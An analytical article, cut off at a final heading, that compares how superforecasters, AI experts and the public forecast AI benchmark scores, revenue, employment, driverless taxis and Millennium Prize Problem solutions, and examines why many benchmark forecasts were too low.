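The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the clearest comparison between the groups. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the median expert 3.4, which would mean a doubling about every seven months. The public's median was 3 hours.

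On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, more than seven months away. It was 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

The survey stayed open for three days after METR's announcement, so some panelists may have known the result when they answered. If so, the medians are probably slightly higher than they would have been otherwise.

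Todd says that AI reached three hours in April, perhaps because he counts from the model's release rather than from METR's update. He had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in late October he thought this was on track. If the final figure is 6 hours, the superforecasters' median forecast, made only eight months ahead, will have been about 40% too low. The highest value measured so far, 3 hours and 6 minutes, does not show that superforecasters or experts were wrong.

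### Revenue

Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Todd. It had reached $100 billion by July.

So far, this miss is smaller than those on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. The companies had passed the forecast by 11% with five months left, and the final gap will depend on how quickly they grow in that time.

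Todd's own forecast may be wrong in the other direction. He now thinks his median of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 might be too high, though the result could still fall within his range. Revenue depends not only on what AI can do but also on prices, competition and how much customers are willing to spend, so a forecaster who raised all her AI forecasts by the same proportion after the benchmark surprises could easily overestimate it.

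### AI at work

LEAP asked forecasters what percentage of US working hours would be assisted by generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%. He counts this as another forecast that was too low.

The original survey makes this much less clear. Murphy and colleagues explain that panelists saw a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of a paper by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

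A forecast of 4% therefore meant that AI use would double from the figure shown to the panelists. If the true starting value was 4.1%, use grew by only about 40%, so the panelists underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth.

Even this is uncertain, because the range for 2024 is wide enough to include the figure for the end of 2025. The result is also well within the spread of the experts' combined forecasts, which had a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points. The result is therefore weak evidence that anyone underestimated how fast people would start using AI at work.

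### A virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also released a study of biosecurity forecasts on 1 July 2025. Participants estimated when an AI system would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Both the experts and the superforecasters typically expected this to happen in 2030 or later. OpenAI's o3 model reached that level in April 2025, before FRI published the forecasts.

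These forecasts were about five years too late for a capability that was only months away. Unlike the XPT forecasters in 2022, these forecasters could already see how much language models had improved. As with the XPT benchmarks, though, we can't tell from this error whether they were also wrong about the risk of a dangerous outbreak.

### Jobs and economic growth

Forecasters have done better on the wider economy. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, and that he and most other forecasters had expected this.

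LEAP asked how much the number of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs in the US would change from January 2025 to the end of 2027 and to the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that superforecasters, experts and the public generally expected no significant losses of blue-collar or service jobs by either date. The experts were less confident about white-collar work. Their median forecast was 2% growth by the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued, and a quarter of them expected a fall of more than 4%.

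Panelists gave several reasons for expecting AI to change employment slowly. Some thought companies would move people to new tasks. Others wrote that when AI speeds up one part of the economy, the parts it cannot speed up become more important as bottlenecks. The bottleneck argument can be right even if AI systems improve very quickly, so the benchmark results do not refute it.

The absence of a large effect so far is a success for these forecasts, but the evidence has limits. The first official answers to LEAP's employment question will not come until after the end of 2027. As Murphy and colleagues point out, the question is also about the total number of jobs, not AI's effect on that number. Employment could stay steady because AI has done little, or because new jobs have replaced those it eliminated.

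Someone who expected AI systems to improve very little would have correctly forecast a small economic effect, but for the wrong reason. A better test is whether a forecaster expected both rapid improvement and a slow economic response. Todd did fairly well on this test. He expected more progress than most panelists, but wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. The groups' medians don't show how many superforecasters held both views.

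### Were superforecasters the slowest?

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it by less, and that only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.

LEAP's results support his claim about the public. Murphy and colleagues compared experts and the public on 68 forecasts in which a higher number clearly meant more AI progress. Several of these covered different dates or percentiles for the same question. The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%. Since outcomes have mostly been higher than the experts' medians, the public's lower forecasts were usually further off than the experts'.

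The case against superforecasters is weaker, because their forecasts were usually close to the experts'. The gap between the groups was often far smaller than the gap between either group and what happened. FRI found the same pattern in the survey of late 2025, with experts tending to expect more progress where the groups disagreed. But superforecasters gave the highest forecast of the three groups on the time horizon in 2026, which doesn't fit Todd's ranking.

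Superforecasters may also have changed their minds more than the experts did. In 2025 and again in 2026, FRI asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average hardly changed. A ranking of the groups based mainly on 2025 forecasts may not describe how they compare now.

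Todd's scoring also has some weaknesses. He mostly compares medians with outcomes, which ignores how uncertain the forecasters were. He is also a member of the panel, and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so fast progress supports his own position, though he lists his own forecasts among those that were too slow. He counts three of his LEAP forecasts as within his range and two as much too low. If he means the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect, so the size of the two misses is more worrying than their number.

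The timing of his article creates another bias. A forecast of the highest score by December can turn out to be too low by October, if the record has already passed it, but it can't turn out to be too high until the deadline. Anyone who checks the results early will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates. This is a reason to expect the final scores for 2026 to look a little less one-sided, but it doesn't explain the FrontierMath result, because 94% is far above even the experts' median for 2030.

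The question on driverless taxis will be a better test of whether experts forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters, because the groups gave very different answers. LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would be driverless in 2027. The median expert said 7%, the median member of the public 5% and the median superforecaster 2%. The share was about 0.27% at the end of 2024. One panelist extrapolated the growth of Waymo's fleet and got 1.4% for that company alone in January 2028. If Tesla and other companies expand slowly, the superforecasters will be closest.

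## How does a superforecaster work through a question about AI?

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained two of his forecasts in an interview with FRI. He predicted that driverless taxis would spread more slowly than the experts expected, and he gave AI twice the typical panelist's probability of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. He gave the interview after making the forecasts and reading other panelists' explanations, so his actual reasoning was probably less orderly than his account.

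### Driverless taxis

The question was what percentage of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 2030 would be in vehicles classified as SAE Level 4 or above. SAE International, an engineering organisation, defines levels of driving automation. A Level 4 car needs no human driver, though it may work only in certain areas or conditions.

Mayland began by splitting the question into parts. He checked that "ride-hailing" meant what he thought. He also noticed that the answer depended partly on whether SAE would change its definition of Level 4 before 2030. He looked at how stable the definition had been and decided that a change was unlikely. Checks like these usually don't change the forecast, but a forecaster who skips them can get the question wrong even after correctly predicting how self-driving cars will develop.

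He then looked for a base rate. This is normally how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, but for a quantity like this one, the starting point is its latest known value. FRI had told panelists that the share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. Mayland went through the calculation and considered whether FRI would calculate the final answer the same way. The 0.27% covered only Waymo, which publishes good data, while the final answer would also depend on Tesla, Uber, Lyft and perhaps others that might publish less. His concern was sensible, since FRI later had to revise the starting value for its question about AI at work.

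Mayland then chose a growth curve. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Mayland thought driverless taxis were near the start of the steep part. Using Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis, he assumed that the share would double every year.

| Last quarter of | Share if it doubles every year | Share if it triples every year |
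|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2025 | 0.54% | 0.81% |
| 2026 | 1.08% | 2.43% |
| 2027 | 2.16% | 7.29% |
| 2028 | 4.32% | 21.9% |
| 2029 | 8.64% | 65.6% |
| 2030 | 17.28% | over 100% |

Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which is 0.27% doubled three times and six times. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, which is 0.27% tripled three times. Probably few of the experts calculated it that way, but in effect they and Mayland disagree about whether the share will double or triple each year.

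Neither rate can last, because tripling takes the share past 100% in 2030 and doubling does so in 2033. On a standard S-curve, the ratio of driverless trips to all other trips doubles each year, instead of the share itself. A curve that starts at 0.27% and levels off at 100% reaches 14.8% in 2030, so ignoring the slowdown added only a few points to Mayland's forecast. The slowdown matters less for 2027 than the fact that the baseline covers one quarter and the question covers a full year. If the share doubles steadily, it will average about 1.7% over 2027, rather than 2.2%.

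Finally, Mayland did a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and tries to explain why. If his forecast was too low, he thought the most likely explanation was that regulators had been lenient and Elon Musk had turned a large number of existing Teslas into Level 4 taxis at once. If it was too high, there might have been an accident followed by a regulatory backlash. A single year without growth would halve his forecasts, to about 1.1% in 2027 and 8.6% in 2030.

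### Why he expected deployment to lag

Mayland guessed that he forecast lower than the experts because he gave more weight to regulation and other practical barriers. He compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. For example, cars may be able to drive themselves well long before companies build enough of them and get permission to run them city by city. He still expects driverless cars to eventually take nearly the whole market.

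This is a good reason to expect slower growth than AI progress alone would suggest, but it doesn't show how much slower. Mayland got the doubling from Waymo data, not from the battery comparison. The comparison also depends on companies mainly needing more cars and permits. If a company already has hundreds of thousands of cars on the road and needs only better software, deployment could catch up very suddenly, a possibility he raised in his pre-mortem.

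The median superforecaster also answered about 2% for 2027, so Mayland's reasoning on this question may be fairly typical. His forecast about mathematics was not typical.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of these problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

| By the end of | Mayland | Panel medians |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | about 10% |
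| 2030 | 40% | about 20% |
| 2040 | 80% | about 60% |

Again, Mayland began with the resolution criteria. For AI to have "substantially assisted", five mathematicians who specialise in the problem would have to agree that its contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". He thought people might interpret this generously, and allowed for some uncertainty about it.

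The word "solved" had a much larger effect on his forecast, because under LEAP's criteria a problem is solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says it is. According to its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a solution only if mathematicians generally accept it and at least two years have passed since it appeared in a qualifying outlet.

For the question to resolve as yes by the end of 2027, someone therefore had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, less than four months after the LEAP survey closed. The institute would also have to approve it almost immediately after the two years ended. It took seven years to approve the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem it has recognised as solved. Mayland considered the chance negligible and put it at 2%. A forecast of zero would have been a mistake, since the Clay Mathematics Institute's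 *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives the institute sole authority to modify or interpret the rules.

If the answer is no, his Brier score will be 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 10%. The panel's 10% is hard to justify under the two-year rule, so many panelists probably either missed the rule or answered a looser question about what AI would be able to do.

For the later dates, he needed to estimate how often anyone solves such a problem. FRI's interviewer suggested one solution every 25 years, because the list dates from 2000. That is 4% a year, or about 18% over five years. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the list. They are roughly 100 years old on average, and mathematicians have solved one, which suggests about 1% a year, or 5% over five years.

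The institute chose these problems because they were still unsolved in 2000, so the years before then could not have contained a solution. Their long history is good evidence that they are hard, but counting those years makes his base rate too low. The interviewer's figure avoids this bias, though it relies on a single event. Both rates describe mathematicians working without much help from AI, and Mayland's 40% for 2030 is far above either.

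He was unsure how much to infer from AI's scores on mathematics tests. The hardest FrontierMath problems seemed closer to the Millennium Prize Problems than Olympiad questions did, but the prize problems require deep thought over a very long time. He also kept in mind Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are very hard for humans can be easy for computers, and the reverse. His sense that these problems were extremely difficult might therefore be a poor guide to how difficult they would be for AI.

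A remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems, and later press coverage suggested it was the Navier–Stokes problem. Mayland could not judge the mathematics himself, so he had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating, a part of the job he described as being a "bullshit filter".

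A forecaster who dismissed Hassabis's remark as hype would have missed useful information. Hassabis had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, but he also knew about work that outsiders could not see. He was roughly right about the timing. A claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem arrived about 20 months later, although it came from OpenAI.

In his pre-mortem for this question, Mayland worried both that he had overestimated how hard the problems were for AI and that he had believed too much hype. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. A forecaster who thinks this should raise their estimate until the two errors seem equally likely.

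He could only guess why the panel's 2030 forecast was so much lower. Some panelists may never have seen Hassabis's remark, and others may have expected the institute to take a long time. So we can't tell how much of the gap between 20% and 40% came from disagreement about AI.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes prize problem is whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the speed can grow without limit. In its example, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and spins faster and faster, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof around 88 hours after OpenAI started the first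 agents.

OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. This is strong evidence that the proof contains no faulty steps, but people still have to check that the statement at the top of the code is the real prize problem and that the code contains the same argument as the written paper.

On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the code does not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks this is probably not fatal, because the code seems to contain a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So there is better evidence for the result than for the argument in the 166-page paper.

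Mathematicians have also disagreed about where the ideas came from, which could affect whether LEAP's five specialists would call the AI's contribution original. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) described the proof's strategy as closely related to one suggested by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. By mid-October, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, experts who had read more of the proof were telling Scientific American that it increasingly seemed not to follow their strategy.

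OpenAI's result fits the institute's official description, which accepts a breakdown caused with the help of a smooth outside force. But many mathematicians care more about what happens to the fluid without an outside force, and OpenAI's proof doesn't settle that.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper that claims to settle the case without a force. If they are right, they have also solved the official problem, because zero counts as a smooth force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate Alpöge and Buckmaster have not yet released, and that no one outside the team has reported confirming that the Lean statement matches the real problem.

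As of late November 2026, AI has probably helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but the solution has not been through the institute's process. News outlets disagree on whether to count the problem as solved. On the day of the announcement, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* called it the second Millennium Prize Problem ever solved, while the Hindustan Times article from November still counted only the Poincaré conjecture.

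### Right under the rules, wrong about the capability

Even if OpenAI's paper already counts as published, the institute can't consider it before September 2028. LEAP's 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as no, and Mayland's 2% will get an excellent score. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize, but this may not matter for the later dates, since the institute doesn't accept direct submissions from anyone. But the 2030 question can resolve as yes only if someone publishes a proof in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028.

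Most people who look up a forecast like this want to know how good AI will be at mathematics, not how quickly a prize committee works. Mayland's 2% would have badly misled them if they hadn't read his explanation. Todd treats his own forecast of 7% by December 2027 as a statement about AI's ability, and calls it "woefully off". Yet if the question resolves as no, his forecast will have a Brier score of about 0.005, which is very good.

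Mayland's forecast for 2030 is a better guide to what he expected from AI. Subtracting the two-year delay turns his 2% and 40% into forecasts of a publication by the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. If he spread the extra 38 points evenly over those three years, he gave about a 15% chance that a successful proof would appear by the end of 2026. The same calculation with the panel's 20% for 2030, again starting from 2%, gives 8%. These figures are rough, and the chance of a correct proof should be a bit higher than the chance of one that wins acceptance in time. But they suggest that the September announcement should have surprised Mayland too, though less than it surprised the typical panelist.

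The same proof can count as a success, a failure or a borderline case, depending on the question's wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. OpenAI's researchers chose the problem, moved agents onto it and passed useful ideas between groups of agents, so forecasters could argue about whether the system operated independently. The prediction market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* requires agreement among experts rather than a prize or journal publication, but it pays out only if Google DeepMind's team publishes the solution.

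FRI had a good reason to rely on the institute, whose verdict will be much harder to dispute than news reports. Forecasters could already cite one outlet that says the problem is solved and another that says it isn't. But it would have been more useful to ask separately when a proof that later wins acceptance would first appear and when the institute would recognise it. The forecasts would then have shown how much of the delay panelists expected to come from AI and how much from the rules.

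A question's rules also need to cover partial results. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory in physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the proof on 10 November. The second half remains open, so the proof does not count on a question about solving the whole problem.

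### Another Millennium problem by the end of the year

The two-year rule doesn't justify every low forecast. Superforecasters interviewed by FRI gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, the chance would have been close to zero, so they were presumably forecasting whether someone would find a solution, whether or not the prize had been awarded by then.

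On 20 November, the same day as the second Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and found every step valid. Someone outside the project also needs to confirm that the code states the real hypothesis, so Understanding AI goes slightly too far in concluding that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs have bugs. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98% or 99% sure that the proof was correct.

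If the proof holds, the 10% forecast will score very badly. But it wasn't obviously careless, because a 10% chance within a few months is many times higher than the historical rate of one solution in 25 years would suggest.

### Dropping an assumption

Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who writes a newsletter about forecasting, has published an example of revising a view when the reason for it fails. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He suspected that the models were unsuited to the task because they did not seem good at producing new insights near the limits of human knowledge.

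A year later, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this was clearly no longer true, because language models were solving important open problems in mathematics. He now thinks AI systems are close to human performance at forecasting. Todd had relied on a similar assumption when he gave his 7%, expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

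De Neufville had stated his reason, so he could tell when to abandon it. But success in mathematics is only indirect evidence about political forecasting, because software can check a proof immediately, while no one can check an election forecast until the votes are in. He also cites results from contests between AI systems and people, which are better evidence. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, which gives him a stake in the conclusion.

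## Why were their forecasts of AI benchmarks too low?

The forecasts were probably too low because most forecasters expected progress on benchmarks to slow down, and it didn't. Many seem to have extrapolated from an older, slower trend or thought that AI had already made its fastest gains. Old data, distrust of AI companies and doubts about whether anyone would publish new scores may have lowered the forecasts further.

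There is little direct evidence of what superforecasters were thinking. LEAP panelists explain their forecasts in writing, but the explanations Murphy and colleagues quote come from experts or from people they don't identify by group. In the XPT, each team wrote a joint summary of its members' arguments. Hadshar quotes many of these summaries, but they cover when advanced AI will arrive, how much computing power it will use and how dangerous it will be, not benchmark scores.

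Superforecasters and experts made similar forecasts in LEAP and may have had similar reasons, though people can also agree for very different ones. In the late 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found deep disagreements among forecasters who expected AI's effects to go in the same direction. Some thought the rush to build data centres was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn much more without hiring anyone.

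### Continuing the older trend

LEAP's question about time horizons gives the best clue to which growth rate forecasters used. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median superforecaster expected it to reach 3.5 hours by 31 December. That is a 2.33-fold increase, or 1.22 doublings in 255 days, which implies a doubling time of about 209 days.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | 80% horizon on 31 December 2026 |
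|---|---|---|
| Public's median forecast | 255 days | 3.0 hours |
| Experts' median forecast | 216 days | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 209 days | 3.5 hours |
| METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.5 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute's estimate | 4.2 months | 6.0 hours |

The superforecasters' forecast almost exactly matches the result of extrapolating METR's long-run trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, estimated a much shorter doubling time in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), but published it in May, probably too late for most panelists to use.

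A forecaster might prefer the longer trend because it rests on more data. After a few unusually good releases, it is hard to tell whether progress has sped up for good or will fall back to its old rate. This time progress had sped up. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering). The rate for other models was 6 points a year.

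Todd says this was a big reason his own forecasts were too low. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number about halfway between the two trends. He had corrected this by the end of the year, and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

The match with METR's trend doesn't prove that superforecasters reasoned this way. The 207-day figure is for the 50% horizon, and the superforecasters were forecasting the 80% horizon. Their median also combines forecasts from people who may have used different methods. Some could have expected fast growth but allowed for METR being slow to measure new models.

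Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that many panelists expected growth to slow even from the older rate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. At the older rate, doubling every 209 days from 1.5 hours, it would get there in September 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Together, the experts' medians for the two questions imply a doubling about every seven months in 2026, and then only one every two and a half to three years.

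Forecasters could easily have found the faster rate. As early as the summer of 2025, one LEAP expert wrote that METR's results implied growth of 4 to 10 times a year. At that rate, a 1.5-hour horizon in April 2026 would reach about 4 to 7.5 hours by the end of December.

Even people who followed AI closely could forecast too low. The mid-January predictions for the year in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) included a forecast for the 50% time horizon that already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

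### The shape of a benchmark's curve

Benchmark scores usually rise along an S-shaped curve that is steepest around 50%. A forecaster who sees only the slow start and extends it in a straight line will predict scores that are too low.

This is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of problems an AI system solves. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 5% and its log-odds rise by 1 each year.

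| Year | Log-odds | Score | Straight line from the first year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | −1.94 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | −0.94 | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 51% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 1.06 | 74% | 35% |

The AI system improves at a constant rate in log-odds, but by the fourth year a straight-line forecast of its percentage score is less than half the true score. Todd says he made a version of this mistake. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%.

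This can't be the main reason for the panel's low FrontierMath forecasts, because even a straight-line extrapolation would have given higher ones. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, the figure panelists saw. A straight line through these points reaches 34% at the end of 2025 and about 77% at the end of 2027. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert predicted 31% and 55% for those dates, and 75% for the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts.

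The typical panelist seems to have expected progress to slow down. Many who gave low forecasts wrote that AI had already made its fastest gains and was approaching the flat end of the S-curve. Others doubted that more computing time per problem would overcome basic limits in how models work, or thought there was too little good mathematical text to train them on.

Panelists with high forecasts pointed out that the best score had been rising by about 5 points every couple of months and that gains should speed up as the score approached 50%. They understood the curve better, because a score of 19% is on the early part of an S-curve that ends near 100% and so gives no reason to expect smaller gains. Forecasters who expected gains to shrink needed other evidence that the technology itself was nearing its limits.

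The benchmark's design offers one such reason. About a quarter of the problems are close to the hardest undergraduate level, half need serious graduate-level knowledge, and the last quarter need an expert in the subject. A forecaster might have expected AI systems to solve most of the first two groups and then get stuck, which would give a score of about 75%. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was also 75%, though this may be a coincidence.

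Extrapolating in log-odds would not have been reliable either. Using the same two scores, it gives about 77% by the end of 2025, two years before the straight line reaches that level. The actual score was 40%, much closer to the median expert's forecast of 31%. With only two scores, a small difference in where the curve starts can change the forecast enormously.

### Old starting scores

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster starts from an old score, even if she is right about how quickly AI will improve. Many superforecasters in the XPT started from an old score at first because they didn't know about Minerva.

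Forecasts for FrontierMath in 2025 had the same problem. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* compares forecasts that people made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The model raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so by the end of 2024 the best score had already passed the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. People who forecast after the announcement gave much higher numbers.

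The LEAP panelists saw a starting score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests. Soon after they answered, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29%. We can estimate how much this mattered by adding the same jump in log-odds to the experts' forecasts.

| End of | Median expert forecast | Forecast adjusted for the later starting score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 44% | 40% |
| 2030 | 75% | 84% | 94% by September 2026 |

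The old starting score is enough to explain the panel's small underestimate for 2025. But it explains only part of the much larger underestimate for 2030, since AI systems passed even the adjusted forecast more than four years early.

### Base rates and past disappointments

Superforecasters' habit of expecting little change may also have led them to give low probabilities to dramatic results, such as an AI system winning Olympiad gold.

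The XPT teams gave several arguments for this caution. One team noted that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years, and that many had failed to allow for the difficulties. It thought its members differed mainly in whether they projected from very recent trends or took the long view. Another team warned that earlier kinds of machine learning had also improved quickly before reaching their limits, and that nobody can tell during the fast part of an S-curve when progress will slow.

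Other XPT participants argued the opposite, noting that AI researchers had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected and that language models had surprised many observers that year. Some thought that larger models and more computing power might be enough, without any new breakthrough. One team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

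Whether base rates lead to low forecasts depends on which past cases the forecaster chooses. One LEAP expert looked at earlier benchmarks instead of the whole history of AI, and noted that the best score on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. The expert thought that if FrontierMath followed the same pattern, a score of 70–80% or more was plausible by 2028. This forecast was still too slow, but much closer than the panel's median. Another panelist gave the example of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that AI systems had nearly solved less than two years after its release.

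One panelist sensibly objected to this comparison, pointing out that researchers had made many older benchmarks just hard enough for the AI of the time, while FrontierMath tests the limits of what humans can do. A forecaster in 2025 therefore had some reason to think AI systems would take longer to solve FrontierMath, though they didn't.

The habit of assuming no change can explain only part of the error on questions about scores, because the median expert expected the FrontierMath score to roughly quadruple by 2030. The habit probably did more harm on yes/no questions, where a forecaster can give a dramatic event a 2% probability and feel that she has allowed for it.

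### Will anyone report the score?

Benchmark questions usually depend on a published result, so a forecaster who thinks an AI system will be good enough may still doubt that anyone will test it or announce the score. Epoch AI thinks such doubts help explain why the median forecast for Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, was much too low for 2025. Many of the few dozen people who explained their forecasts expected AI companies to be reluctant to report high scores. Others said the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate its trend. These people were not a sample of superforecasters, but superforecasters could easily have had the same doubts.

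Doubts about whether anyone will report a new result can lower a median forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will, in which case the old score will stand. Her overall median is then only the 29th percentile of the scores she expects if someone does report a new result, because (0.5 − 0.3)/0.7 is about 0.29. If she thinks the chance of no new report is over 50%, her median should be the old score, however quickly she expects AI to improve.

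The worry is reasonable for some benchmarks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR has limited capacity, so it may take some time to measure a new model or skip it. This could be one reason panelists expected an eight-hour horizon so late.

Forecasters also wondered whether companies would try to improve on a particular test. One of the XPT's definitions of advanced AI required a system to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one team pointed out that researchers might choose to work on a different game. In LEAP, some people doubted that AI companies cared about mathematics. Others replied that companies would keep investing in it because it brings prestige and is useful in many areas of research.

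This explanation works less well for FrontierMath, because Epoch AI runs the tests itself. It also can't explain why forecasters were surprised by scores that companies had a strong incentive to advertise.

### Distrust of AI companies

AI companies have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, and forecasters know this. One LEAP expert called the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would soon write 90% of code a "fantastic dud", and another said that Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars for ages.

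The same distrust affected forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems. Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis's remark that Google DeepMind was close to solving one. Most of those with low forecasts didn't mention it, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems. The president had no product to sell, but could still have been wrong.

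Some XPT participants distrusted almost everyone who expected fast progress. They thought experts were usually too optimistic about their own fields, and one team cited an argument that Metaculus forecasts about technology were too optimistic as well. Treating every high forecast as a sign of bias prevents a forecaster from learning from the accurate ones.

Todd suggests discounting AI leaders' predictions less heavily. He thinks people would have done well over the past 18 months by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. This rule is based on hindsight over a short period, so it may not hold in future, but it would have been better than ignoring the leaders altogether.

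Distrust can't fully explain the low benchmark forecasts, though. The rise from 1% to 19% on FrontierMath was a measured result, and forecasters could have extrapolated from it without believing any company's predictions.

### Too little time?

LEAP's superforecasters typically spent about 15 to 18 minutes on each question. The FrontierMath question asked for nine numbers (three for each of three dates) and an explanation. That left little time to look up recent results or compare growth curves. Todd describes his own LEAP forecasts as rushed.

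Eli Lifland has made a similar complaint about forecasting in general. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* quotes him as saying that AI safety most needs "deep research into specific topics rather than shallow guesses".

But there isn't much evidence that more time would have fixed the forecasts. LEAP's timer stops when someone leaves the survey page, even to do research, so the true times are probably longer. Experts spent only about half as long as superforecasters and made slightly higher forecasts. XPT participants had months for their answers and still greatly underestimated AI progress.

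FRI also tried giving people much more time in a later project on AI risk. Its 22 participants formed two groups, one that put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, says the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely understood each other's arguments, but hardly moved closer together. Benchmark forecasts may be easier to improve than views about extinction, since a forecaster can check recent scores in a few minutes. Using AI systems every day might also teach people things that more reading would not.

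### When caution was right

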